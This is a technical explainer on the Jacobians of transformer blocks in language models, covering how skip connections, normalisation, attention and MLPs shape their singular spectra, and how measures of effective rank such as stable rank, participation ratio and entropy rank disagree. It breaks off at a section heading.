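# Measuring the effective rank of transformer block Jacobians and their stability across inputs

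## What the Jacobian of a transformer block is

The Jacobian of a transformer block is a matrix of derivatives that describes how the block's output changes when its input changes slightly. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, and a block is one of the layers, usually a few dozen, that a transformer applies in sequence. A block is not a linear function, so no single matrix reproduces its behaviour on every input, but near any given input the Jacobian closely approximates how the output changes. Linear algebra can then show precisely which small input changes the block amplifies there, which it nearly eliminates, and what output change each one produces. It is harder to measure whether the same description holds for another token or prompt.

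### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has d = 4,096 and 32 blocks. The model keeps one such vector at every token position from the first block to the last. Researchers call it the residual stream, because each block adds something to the vector and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the standard block as two additions:

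h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_out = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention, the only part of the block that carries information from one position to another. For each position, it weights the positions available to it by how well their vectors match that position's vector, then adds up transformed copies of those vectors using the weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that acts on each position separately. A normalisation step, omitted from the two lines, rescales the vector before it enters each of these components. The h and h′ terms that pass through unchanged are the skip connections.

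In the models considered here, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, because the model's task is to predict the next token.

### A matrix for small changes

A smooth function looks straight at close range. Take a function of two numbers with two outputs:

f(x, y) = (4xy, 1.5(y² − x²))

At the point (1, 1) the output is (4, 0). The Jacobian contains the four partial derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each input. Its rows are (4y, 4x) and (−3x, 3y), which at (1, 1) are (4, 4) and (−3, 3). Multiplying this matrix by a small step gives the predicted change in the output. For the step (0.01, 0.01), the prediction is (0.08, 0) and the true change is (0.0804, 0). For a step ten times as long, the prediction is (0.8, 0) and the true change is (0.84, 0), so the error is a hundred times as large.

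The prediction concerns changes only. Multiplying the same matrix by the input itself, (1, 1), gives (8, 0), which is twice the actual output.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into separate stretches. Austin (2009), in *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition*, explains it through a picture: for any 2 × 2 matrix, some grid of perpendicular lines lands on another grid of perpendicular lines. The grid turns and stretches, but it does not skew. A linear algebra course on MIT OpenCourseWare happens to decompose the very matrix above, with this result:

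- a step along (1, 1)/√2 comes out along (1, 0), stretched by 4√2, or about 5.66;
- a step along (1, −1)/√2 comes out along (0, −1), stretched by 3√2, or about 4.24.

Every other step is a mixture of these two, so the list is a full description of the matrix. The stretch factors are the singular values, and in descending order they form the spectrum. The input directions are the right singular vectors v, and the output directions are the left singular vectors u. In symbols, with σ for the singular values,

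J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with one term for each direction. If σ₁ is far larger than the rest, the first term is nearly the whole matrix, and the block responds to almost nothing except the component of a change that lies along v₁. In a block with d = 4,096 the sum has 4,096 terms, and the interest lies in how many of them a good approximation needs.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales an eigenvector, which is a vector that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself. The example matrix has no real eigenvectors because its eigenvalues are the complex pair 3.5 ± 3.4i. Singular values exist for every matrix and measure how much it stretches its inputs, whatever direction the outputs point in.

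### Many tokens at once

For a prompt of n tokens, a transformer block maps n input vectors of dimension d to n output vectors of the same dimension, so its full Jacobian is an nd × nd matrix. This matrix divides into n² token-pair Jacobians of size d × d, each of which is the derivative of one output vector with respect to one input vector. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, define their measurements on these smaller matrices and point out that a token-pair Jacobian is zero whenever its input token comes after its output token. So n(n − 1)/2 of the n² token-pair Jacobians, just under half, are zero.

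For Llama 3.1 8B and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the full Jacobian of one block has about 17 trillion entries, which take up about 67 terabytes at four bytes each. The part for a single pair of tokens has 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. *Chaos in reason* (2026), an analysis of language models that reason step by step, therefore works on one component of the block at a time. This is easy for the MLP and the normalisation because they act on each token separately, so their Jacobians are zero except in the parts that link a token to itself.

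The chain rule shows how the components combine. Write A for the derivative of the attention output at a position with respect to the input at some position, and M for the derivative of the MLP at the output position, with normalisation folded into both. A token's effect on itself is then

J = (I + M)(I + A) = I + A + M + MA

where I is the identity matrix, the contribution of the skip connection. An earlier token's effect on a later one is (I + M)A. It contains no bare identity, since the skip connection never crosses from one position to another.

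The Jacobian J describes how a small change in a token's residual vector before the block changes the same token's vector after it. Subtracting the identity gives the branch Jacobian, R = J − I, which describes how that small change affects what the block adds to the vector.

### Choices that change the answer

Two research groups that report "the effective rank of the Jacobian", meaning the number of directions with appreciable weight, may have measured quite different objects.

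The skip connection alone can change the effective rank from its minimum to almost its maximum. Suppose a block with d = 4,096 adds to the stream only along a unit vector v, with R = 3vvᵀ. Then R has one nonzero singular value, while J = I + R has one singular value of 4 and 4,095 singular values of 1. The participation ratio, a common way of counting the directions with appreciable weight, is 1 for R and about 3,900 for J. The identity also affects comparisons between inputs. Because it is the same for every prompt, two Jacobians that contain it will resemble each other even if their R terms are unrelated.

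*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports that the ratio of R's overall size to J's in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.963 in early blocks to 0.518 in late ones. Much of the structure of a late block's J therefore comes from the skip connection.

The Jacobian also depends on the choice of token pair. A token's effect on itself runs through both the MLP and attention, while its effect on a later token must first pass through attention. These two kinds of effect need not have similar spectra or directions. Aubry and colleagues found that the effects of different tokens on themselves were strongly aligned, while the effects of one token on another were aligned to varying degrees.

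Depth matters even more, because the Jacobian of several blocks in a row is the product of their Jacobians, and such products tend to stretch a few directions much more than the rest. If each of 32 blocks stretches one direction 1.2 times as much as another, and the directions stay lined up from block to block, the product stretches the first about 340 times as much as the second. Fernando and Guitchounts report the entropy rank, another count of effective directions, which they compute from squared singular values. It is about 436 for the last block of Llama 3.1 8B and 6.7 for the product of all 32, so the product's rank is a poor guide to how any single block behaves.

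*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) also covers the whole network, from the input embeddings to the output, and finds that a few singular vectors suffice. However, it uses the detached Jacobian instead of the true one. The detached Jacobian is computed by freezing the network's input-dependent factors before differentiating, so that multiplying the matrix by the input gives the output exactly. The true Jacobian lacks this property, as the (8, 0) above illustrates.

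The Jacobian also depends on which other tokens are in the block's input. Fernando and Guitchounts took the last token's residual vector from each of 1,000 passages of text and ran it through an isolated copy of the block with no other tokens. The vector still reflects the passage, because earlier blocks computed it from the passage. But with only one token in the input, attention must give it a weight of exactly 1, whatever its vector contains. In a real prompt that weight may be small, and a change to the token also shifts the weights on all the earlier tokens. The lone-token Jacobian therefore includes the token's own contribution to attention at full weight and omits the effect of shifting the weights. This takes far less computation but removes one of the ways in which context could alter the map.

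Finally, some published matrices are Jacobians averaged over many inputs. The Jacobian lens, a tool from researchers at Anthropic for reading a model's intermediate states, uses such an average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one d × d matrix per layer, which maps directions at that layer to directions at the final layer. In that paper, the average covers the positions of 1,000 prompts. A later variant sorts the activations into eight clusters and averages within each, on the grounds that a single average mixes positions where the model does very different things.

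In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) average activations instead of Jacobians. To steer a model's behaviour, they compute one Jacobian at the mean activation over a set of prompts. For a nonlinear block, this generally differs from the mean of the Jacobians computed at each prompt's activation, and the mean activation may be a state that no actual prompt produces.

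The table shows how four groups made these choices. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), for example, computed exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last for four language models.

| Work | Skip connection | Token pair | Depth | Context | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubry and colleagues | removed | self and others | one block | full prompt | single |
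| Fernando and Guitchounts | kept and removed | self | one block; product of all | lone token | single and mean |
| Skifstad and colleagues | kept | final token on itself | one block | map restricted to the final token | single; also one at the mean activation |
| Ostrow and colleagues | kept, but no bare identity between different tokens | token on the next token | middle block to last | full prompt, cut to 57 tokens | single and mean |

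No two rows agree. A difference between two published ranks may come from the models, or simply from the columns.

### Two independent questions

Once the Jacobian is defined, we can measure how many singular directions have appreciable singular values at a given input, and whether the same directions do at other inputs. Neither result constrains the other, so a low effective rank at each input does not imply that the dominant directions are stable across inputs.

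The function f from earlier is an example of this. The points (√2, 0) and (1, 1) are the same distance from the origin, and the Jacobian has the same singular values at both, 4√2 and 3√2. But the top input direction differs by 45 degrees, from (1, 1)/√2 at (1, 1) to (0, 1) at (√2, 0), which the singular values alone don't reveal.

A more extreme case is the function f(x) = ½‖x‖²u, which multiplies a fixed vector u by half the squared length of x. Its Jacobian is uxᵀ, which has rank one at every input except zero. This is the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. The single input direction is x itself, so two inputs at right angles to each other have input directions at right angles too, although the output direction is always u. In contrast, a linear map f(x) = Wx has the Jacobian W everywhere, so its directions are the same for every input, whether there is one of them or thousands.

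If a block's Jacobian has low effective rank at each input, a few directions are enough to approximate the block near that input with little computation. Replacing the block's local map with one fixed low-rank matrix also requires those directions to stay the same across inputs. The input and output directions need separate checks. For example, if the Jacobian at input x is uxᵀ with u fixed, comparing only left singular vectors would make it look stable, even though its right singular vector changes with x.

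Ostrow and colleagues make this distinction in their theory of the Jacobian lens. For a unit input direction v, they define magnitude as the average length of the response to v, and context coherence as the length of the average response divided by the average length of the responses. Coherence is 1 if the responses point in the same direction in every context, and 0 if they cancel out. The averaged Jacobian stretches v by the product of magnitude, coherence, and a third factor that measures how steady the response is across later token positions. A direction can therefore be weak in the average either because the model hardly responds to it or because the model responds strongly but in different directions across contexts.

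They also give an example in which averaging changes the effective rank itself. Every matrix has the same pairs of input and output directions and the same steeply falling singular values, e^(−β), e^(−2β) and so on, but each matrix assigns the values to the pairs at random. With β = 1, the top direction holds about 86% of the total squared weight in each matrix, so each has an effective rank close to 1. As the number of matrices grows, the singular values of their average become equal, and its effective rank approaches d.

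## Where a block's dependence on its input comes from

A trained block uses the same weights for every prompt, but its Jacobian varies because differentiation leaves input-dependent factors between the weight matrices. Normalisation contributes a scale and a direction, attention contributes its weights and a covariance matrix, and the MLP contributes one or two numbers for each hidden unit. Some of these factors change only the size of the Jacobian, while others rotate its singular vectors and so determine whether directions found on one prompt also apply to another.

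### Normalisation

Most current language models use RMS normalisation, which rescales a vector h so that the root-mean-square of its entries is 1:

N(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

A learned gain then multiplies each entry. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the weight matrices of the following attention step can absorb this gain, so it adds no dependence on the input.

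Differentiating the numerator of h/‖h‖ gives I/‖h‖, and differentiating the denominator gives −hhᵀ/‖h‖³. With ĥ for the unit vector h/‖h‖, the result is

N′(h) = (√d/‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ)

For h = (3, 4), a small step along (3, 4) leaves the normalised vector unchanged, and a small perpendicular step is multiplied by √2/5, or about 0.28. For h = (6, 8), the normalised vector is the same, but the factor is about 0.14.

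A pre-norm model normalises the input of attention and of the MLP, so N′ is the first matrix to act on any change in that input. Doubling a token's vector therefore halves the component's derivative without changing the directions of its singular vectors. This leaves a scale-free measure such as the participation ratio unchanged for the component itself, but changes it for J, because the identity from the skip connection keeps its size while the rest shrinks.

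The stream grows with depth, and *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) derives the rate for untrained networks made of MLP blocks. Each block adds an output of roughly constant size, nearly at right angles to the stream, so ‖h‖² grows linearly and the branch shrinks relative to the skip connection as 1/√ℓ at block ℓ. After 384 blocks, the root-mean-square entry of the stream had risen from 1 to about 14.5. The share of R that Fernando and Guitchounts measured in Llama 3.1 8B also declines with depth.

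The lost direction ĥ matters much less. Attention and the MLP each lose one dimension out of d, and they lose different ones because attention changes the vector before the MLP receives it.

Some models are not pre-norm, and the placement of the normalization determines where N′ appears. In the table, f is attention or the MLP, and f′ is its derivative.

| What the model normalises | Component with its skip connection | Jacobian | Examples |
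|---|---|---|---|
| input (pre-norm) | h + f(N(h)) | I + f′N′ | Llama 3.1 |
| output | h + N(f(h)) | I + N′f′ | OLMo 2, Olmo 3 |
| both | h + N₂(f(N₁(h))) | I + N₂′f′N₁′ | Gemma 2, Trinity Large |
| the sum (post-norm) | N(h + f(h)) | N′(I + f′) | the original transformer of 2017 |

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of editing models to remove their refusals, lists Google's Gemma 4 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3.1 among the models that normalise outputs. Papers often call this arrangement post-norm too, but it leaves the skip connection unchanged, as *LayerRoPE* (2026) notes in a footnote. N′ also multiplies the identity only in true post-norm, where J − I therefore no longer isolates the component's contribution.

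With output normalisation, N′ acts last. It divides by the size of the component's output and removes that output's direction, so the lost direction is on the output side of the matrix. The branch's derivative still tends to shrink as the stream grows. If doubling h multiplies f(h) by a constant, the normalised output stays the same and its derivative halves. An MLP with ReLU units and no bias terms has this property exactly, but the gated MLPs of the OLMo models have it only roughly.

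The gain on a normalised output directly sets the size of the branch, so training can counteract the shrinkage. *LayerRoPE* reports that the MLP output gains in Gemma 2 9B rise almost steadily with depth. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 1/√L as the initial value of that model's output gains, where L is the number of layers.

Code written for pre-norm models can give very wrong results on models that normalise the attention output. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) split the attention output of an Olmo 3 model into each head's contribution. The contributions summed to 3.05 times the correct value without the output normalisation and 0.9999 times with it. Llama 3.1 needed no correction.

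### Attention: the value path and the score path

Attention runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs. Let x_j be the normalised vector at position j. To update position i, a head computes a score s_ij = x_iᵀSx_j for every visible position j. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights p_ij that sum to 1, and the head outputs V Σ_j p_ij x_j.

The d × d matrix S combines the head's query and key weights, and V combines its value and output weights. (In models with rotary position encoding, S also depends on the distance between i and j.) Both matrices map through a space whose dimension is the head width, so neither can have a higher rank than that. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 32 heads and d = 4,096 for the 7B versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, so each head is 128 wide.

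A change in x_j can affect the output at i through the value path, by changing the vector copied from j while the attention weights stay fixed, or through the score path, by changing the attention weights while the copied vectors stay fixed.

The value path contributes p_ijV, which is a fixed matrix times one number.

For the score path, let m_i = Σ_k p_ik x_k be the average of the attended vectors. Raising s_ij by a small ε raises p_ij by p_ij(1 − p_ij)ε and lowers every other weight p_ik by p_ij p_ik ε. The average moves by p_ij(x_j − m_i)ε, towards x_j. A small change δ in the key token x_j raises the score by x_iᵀSδ. The effect of an earlier token j on token i through one head is therefore

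p_ijV + p_ijV(x_j − m_i)(Sᵀx_i)ᵀ

The second term is a column times a row, so it has rank one. This is true however the model computes its scores, because changing one key can affect a later token's attention only through a single number per head. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes how OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 also normalise queries and keys, which makes the row vector more complicated but leaves the rank at one.

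A change in x_i, the token doing the looking, shifts all of its scores at once: s_ik changes by (Sx_k)ᵀδ for every k. Adding up the resulting movements gives VC_iSᵀ, where

C_i = Σ_k p_ik (x_k − m_i)(x_k − m_i)ᵀ

is the covariance of the attended vectors, weighted by attention. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, identified this covariance and used it to prove that attention's derivative has no upper limit if its inputs can grow without limit. Normalisation supplies the limit in practice. A token's full effect on itself through one head is

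p_iiV + p_iiV(x_i − m_i)(Sᵀx_i)ᵀ + VC_iSᵀ

and in a pre-norm model N′ multiplies all of this on the right.

The rest of the prompt affects the Jacobian most directly through the covariance C_i. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two tokens. Then C_i = ¼(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ, and a small change in the query can move the output only along V(x₁ − x₂). Replacing the two tokens changes this direction. With t attended tokens, C_i has rank at most t − 1, so the rank of this part of the Jacobian can increase as the prompt gets longer.

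If all of a head's attention falls on one token, C_i is zero and the query has no effect. *Echo* (2026) derives this result from the exact Jacobian of a head. In Fernando and Guitchounts's single-token measurements, attention has only one token to fall on, so the derivative through the attention scores is zero and attention's derivative reduces to the sum of the V matrices times N′. Almost all rotation of the singular vectors from one passage to the next must then come from the MLP.

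Emadi (2026) shows in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* that the amount of attention weight a bounded change in the scores can move depends on how evenly the weight can be divided between two groups of tokens. The exact factor is 4P(1 − P), where P is the total weight of one group under the most even division. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are uneven but divide into two halves, so the factor is 1, its maximum. The score path therefore need not fade as attention sharpens during training, although the factor does fall to 0.36 when one token has a weight of 0.9.

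In three early training runs of models with 774 million parameters, Emadi saw the average largest weight rise from 0.010 to 0.174, but the factor stayed near 1 for at least half of the sampled positions in every sampled layer. This result concerns only the softmax step, whose largest singular value never exceeds ½, as *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives. The strength of the whole score path also depends on S, on V and on how far apart the attended vectors are, so the formulas do not determine which path dominates in a trained head.

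Prompt length also affects the Jacobian. Castin and colleagues found that, for text inputs to BERT and GPT-2, two older transformers, the largest singular value of attention's full Jacobian, taken over all tokens at once, grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens.

Some layers depart from this scheme. The developers' report *Olmo 3* (2025) states that in three of every four layers, a token attends only to a window of 4,096 positions. In those layers, attention's token-pair Jacobian is exactly zero for tokens outside the window. Qwen3.5 replaces softmax attention in three of every four layers, so the formulas above apply only to the fourth.

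### The MLP: fixed matrices with changing weights

A plain MLP computes W_down φ(W_up x), where φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each of m hidden units separately. Write c_i for the i-th row of W_up, b_i for the i-th column of W_down and a_i = c_i·x for the unit's input. The derivative is

Σ_i φ′(a_i) b_i c_iᵀ

Each b_i c_iᵀ is a rank-one matrix that stays fixed after training. The input determines only the coefficients φ′(a_i). For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, these coefficients are 0 or 1, so the input selects which matrices to add.

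Most recent models use a gated MLP, W_down[φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)], in which ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With e_i for the i-th row of W_gate and g_i = e_i·x, the product rule gives

Σ_i b_i (φ(g_i) c_i + φ′(g_i) a_i e_i)ᵀ

Here the input can change the direction each unit reads as well as the unit's weight. The reading direction can turn within the plane of c_i and e_i, while the unit still writes along its fixed direction b_i. Suppose φ is SiLU, a common smooth relative of ReLU, and g_i = 2, so φ is about 1.76 and φ′ about 1.09. If c_i and e_i are perpendicular unit vectors, changing a_i from 1 to −1 turns the reading direction by about 64 degrees, even though the gate's value stays the same. Freezing the gates before differentiating would remove this effect.

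The sums also give a rough estimate of how similar the Jacobians at two inputs might be. Suppose a plain ReLU MLP has random weights and each input activates an independent random half of the units. About half of the units active for one input are then also active for the other, and the two Jacobians, flattened into vectors, have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. If each input activates only a tenth of the units, the similarity drops to about 0.1. Trained units are not independent in this way, since some are active for nearly every input, but with sparse activation the Jacobian can still change a lot between inputs.

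### Hard limits on rank

Every term in a single head's token-pair Jacobian has V as its leftmost factor, so the Jacobian's rank cannot exceed the head width. In an OLMo 7B model, the limits for 32 heads of width 128 add up to 4,096, which equals d, so head width no longer limits the rank of the heads' combined Jacobian.

When attention heads share keys and values, the rank of one token's effect on a later token is limited. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, each 128 wide. The value path from the earlier token therefore has rank at most 8 × 128 = 1,024, and the score path through the keys adds at most one for each query head. The total is at most 1,056 out of a possible 4,096. The MLP cannot raise this limit, because the full effect is (I + M)A, where A is the attention Jacobian between the two tokens and M is the MLP's Jacobian. *ArchSpace* (2026), a collection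 of experiments on model architecture, includes a model in the style of Qwen3.5 with 16 query heads and 2 sets of keys and values of width 256. By the same count, its full-attention layers have a limit of 528.

This limit does not apply to a token's effect on itself. The skip connection contributes an identity matrix of rank d, and the branch can also have full rank if enough hidden units are active. In an untrained ReLU MLP, about half the units are active on any input. Everett finds that the branch Jacobian therefore reaches full rank, apart from the direction that normalisation removes, once the hidden layer is twice as wide as the stream, and hidden layers are usually about four times as wide.

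At that width, the Marchenko–Pastur law for the spectra of large random matrices predicts that the largest singular value of the active part of W_up is only about six times the smallest. Everett leaves gated units as an open question.

A block has a low effective rank when most of its Jacobian's singular values are small. The architecture does not force them to be small, so they have to be measured.

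### What random weights predict

Random-matrix theory predicts the spectra before training. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) treat the attention weights p_ij for a prompt of n tokens as an n × n matrix. In an untrained layer where every token can attend to every other and the token vectors are orthogonal, the matrix's largest singular value tends to 1 as n grows, while the second shrinks as 1/√n. For a long prompt, the attention matrix is therefore effectively rank one, and every position receives nearly the same average.

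This result concerns mixing across positions, so it has limited bearing on a token-pair Jacobian, which maps between two vectors of length d. If each p_ij is close to 1/n, the value path from one token to another is about V/n, which is small but has the same effective rank as V.

The rest of the spectrum is not simple either. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025) prove in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* that the squared singular values of a random attention matrix deviate from the Marchenko–Pastur law that earlier work had assumed.

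In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) model the Jacobian over depth as a product of random matrices with random on–off gates between them, as in a ReLU network without skip connections. In this model, the leading singular values grow or shrink exponentially with depth, each at its own rate, so the ratios between them grow exponentially too. They also prove that once neighbouring singular values are far enough apart, the dominant singular vectors line up across the partial products.

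In wide networks, though, neighbouring singular values separate slowly, so the spectrum as a whole becomes very steep without any single direction standing out. Their formula describes the limit of great depth and is only a rough guide at 32 layers. For a network of that depth and width 4,096, with half its gates open, it gives a first singular value less than 1% above the second and about 65,000 times the 1,025th.

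Everett expands the product of L block Jacobians with skip connections into paths, each of which goes through some branches and skips the rest. If r is the size of a branch relative to the skip connection, the paths through exactly one branch add up like a random walk, so their total size is about r√L. The effective rank starts to fall when this total becomes comparable in size to the identity.

As depth increases, r shrinks in pre-norm networks and stays constant in post-norm ones. At 384 blocks, the accumulated branches were 2.4 times the size of the skip in pre-norm networks and 14 times in post-norm networks. Everett measures entropy rank, computed from the singular values without squaring them. This rank levelled off in pre-norm networks, staying above 20% of the width across the depths and weight scales tested, and collapsed towards zero in post-norm networks. Normalisation removes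 some directions, but this does not explain the collapse, since leaving the removal out of the derivative changed the rank by at most 0.4% of the width. Networks with normalised branch outputs behaved like pre-norm ones, which puts Olmo 3 in that group even though it is often called post-norm.

These results don't settle what a trained transformer does, because Everett's networks have no attention and their weights are random and independent from block to block. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) extends some of the theory to sparse and weakly correlated weights, but training may give the weights much more structure than that. Fernando and Guitchounts found an entropy rank of 6.7 for all 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, which is under 0.2% of the width and far below Everett's plateau. Part of the gap arises because they use squared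 singular values, which lowers the entropy rank. An untrained copy of the same model is a better control than a theory of simpler networks.

Everett also checked some of the assumptions on GPT-2, using the MLP Jacobians along a single prompt. Before training, the Jacobians of different blocks were as unrelated as random matrices. After training, their average cosine similarity was 0.18 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and their sum was about twice as large as it would be if the blocks were independent.

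Within each MLP of the medium model, the singular vectors of W_up and W_down were, on average, still about as unaligned as random ones. The 20 or so directions at either end of the spectrum were more closely aligned. Everett can reasonably ignore these, because they hardly affect a rank that counts hundreds of directions. But the top directions are what matter for identifying which directions dominate a block and whether the same ones dominate on the next prompt, and the random model fits worst there.

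## Measures of effective rank and how they disagree

An effective rank reduces a spectrum of singular values to one number. For a single token, the Jacobian of one Llama 3.1 8B block has 4,096 singular values. Researchers use at least four formulas for effective rank, and their results on the same spectrum can differ by a factor of more than 40.

The exact rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values, is of little use here because rounding errors alone give almost every computed Jacobian full rank. More generally, a tiny change in a matrix's entries can change its rank (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*).

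### Definitions

As a running example, take a 100 × 100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1.

Threshold rank counts the singular values that pass a cutoff, which in one version is a minimum size. Matlab's default cutoff, as given by Ipsen and Saibaba, is the matrix's larger dimension times the gap between the largest singular value, σ₁, and the next larger floating-point number. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with σ₁ = 10, this cutoff is about 0.004 in single precision and 7 × 10⁻¹² in double precision, so the count can depend on the number format.

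In the other version, the cutoff is a share of the energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values (equal to the sum of the matrix's squared entries). The threshold rank is then the number of leading directions needed to hold, say, 90% of the energy. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses this as its main measure, but describes any choice of share as arbitrary and also reports two other measures. In the running example, the energy is 100 + 99 = 199. The first direction holds 50% of it, reaching 51% takes three directions, and reaching 90% takes 81.

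The other three measures need no cutoff. Let pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² be the share of the energy in direction i. Then

- stable rank = 1/p₁ = Σσᵢ²/σ₁²
- participation ratio = 1/Σpᵢ² = (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴
- entropy rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, all three measures equal k. As the nonzero values become unequal, the measures fall gradually below the exact rank. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) gives the example of n equal shares, where shrinking one slightly lowers the participation ratio to between n − 1 and n.

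All three measures have been called "effective rank". Ipsen and Saibaba list the term as another name for stable rank. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, gave that name to an entropy rank. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, a paper on the structure of conscious experience, uses it for the participation ratio of a Jacobian.

Balduzzi also points out that neuroscientists usually compute the participation ratio on the covariance of neural activity. This measures how widely the activity spreads, not how many directions of change a system transmits. A block's input activations could lie close to a ten-dimensional subspace while the block still responds to changes in thousands of directions.

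### Why the order is fixed

The three measures belong to one family. For a list of shares that sum to 1, the Rényi entropy of order q is

H_q = ln(Σ pᵢ^q)/(1 − q)

As q approaches 1, H_q becomes the Shannon entropy, so exp(H₁) is the entropy rank. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, gives two other cases for weight matrices, with exp(H₂) as the participation ratio and exp(H_∞) as the stable rank. At q = 0, every nonzero share counts as 1, so exp(H₀) is the exact rank.

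A higher order puts more weight on the largest shares and so gives a lower number. To see why, pick a unit of energy at random and note the share p of the direction it belongs to. In the running example, p is about 0.503 roughly half the time and about 0.005 the other half. The measures are reciprocals of different summaries of p:

- the largest possible p is 0.503, which gives a stable rank of 2.0;
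- the arithmetic mean is 0.255, which gives a participation ratio of 3.9;
- the geometric mean is 0.051, which gives an entropy rank of 19.7;
- the harmonic mean is exactly 0.01, which gives the rank, 100.

The largest value is never below the arithmetic mean, which is never below the geometric mean, which is never below the harmonic mean. So for every matrix

stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ entropy rank ≤ rank

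The participation ratio also never exceeds the square of the stable rank, because Σpᵢ² is at least p₁². The entropy rank has no similar upper bound. If one direction holds half the energy and n others share the rest equally, the participation ratio stays below 4 for any n, but the entropy rank is 2√n. Increasing n from 99 to 4,095 raises the entropy rank from about 20 to 128.

### Two spectra, opposite verdicts

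The table compares the running example with a second 100 × 100 matrix, in which each squared singular value is two thirds of the previous one.

| Measure | One value of 10, ninety-nine of 1 | Squares fall by a third at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Entropy rank, squared values | 19.7 | 6.75 |
| Entropy rank, plain values | 88.2 | 13.4 |
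| Directions holding 90% of the energy | 81 | 6 |
| Rank | 100 | 100 |

The first matrix has a lower effective rank than the second by stable rank and participation ratio, but a much higher one by entropy rank and the 90% threshold. Two groups can therefore compute the Jacobians correctly and still disagree about which block has the lower effective rank if they use different formulas.

When a matrix has an effective rank of k, its top k directions can also miss much of its energy. The first matrix has a participation ratio of 3.9, but its top four directions hold only 52% of the energy. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, similarly warns that data with an effective dimension of 2 do not necessarily lie near a plane.

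The measures also differ widely on real data. Del Giudice analysed 30 personality scores from about 617,000 people and got an effective rank of 17.5 from the Shannon entropy, 10.8 from the entropy of order 2 and 4.4 from the entropy of order infinity.

Effective ranks from different papers can also differ because the papers use different formulas. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, measures detached Jacobians by stable rank. Fernando and Guitchounts compare Golden's cumulative values of about 1 to 3 with their own value of about 7. They call their value a participation ratio in that passage, but the formula they give for it elsewhere is the entropy rank. The second matrix in the table has a stable rank of 3 and an entropy rank of 6.75, so the difference in formula could account for most of the gap.

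### Squared or plain values

Roy and Vetterli normalised the singular values, with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, while many later papers normalise their squares. Squaring exaggerates the differences between values, so the entropy rank computed from squares is never higher than the one computed from plain values. In the running example, it is 19.7 with squares and 88.2 with plain values. The inequality chain above uses squares throughout, and the plain-value entropy rank lies between the squared-value entropy rank and the exact rank. *MLoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, notes that entropy rank and participation ratio generally differ and relates them by inequalities.

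The power applied to the singular values can change within a single paper. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) applies Roy and Vetterli's formula to the singular values of weight matrices and to the covariance matrix of a network's features. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred data, so the second use gives the data's squared-value entropy rank. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) computes a "stable rank" from squared covariance eigenvalues, which are proportional to the fourth powers of the data's singular values. On the running example, fourth powers would give 1.01, while the usual stable rank is 1.99.

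Roy and Vetterli's own justification of their measure gives a good reason to prefer squared singular values for a Jacobian. They consider random vectors whose variance along direction i is σᵢ, and count the coefficients needed to approximate products of many such vectors. As the number of vectors grows, the count per vector approaches the entropy rank, so they interpret the entropy rank as an average number of significant dimensions. If small random changes with equal variance in every direction enter a block, the output changes have variance σᵢ² along the i-th left singular vector. Applying the same argument to those outputs gives the entropy rank computed from squared singular values.

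### What the skip connection does to the number

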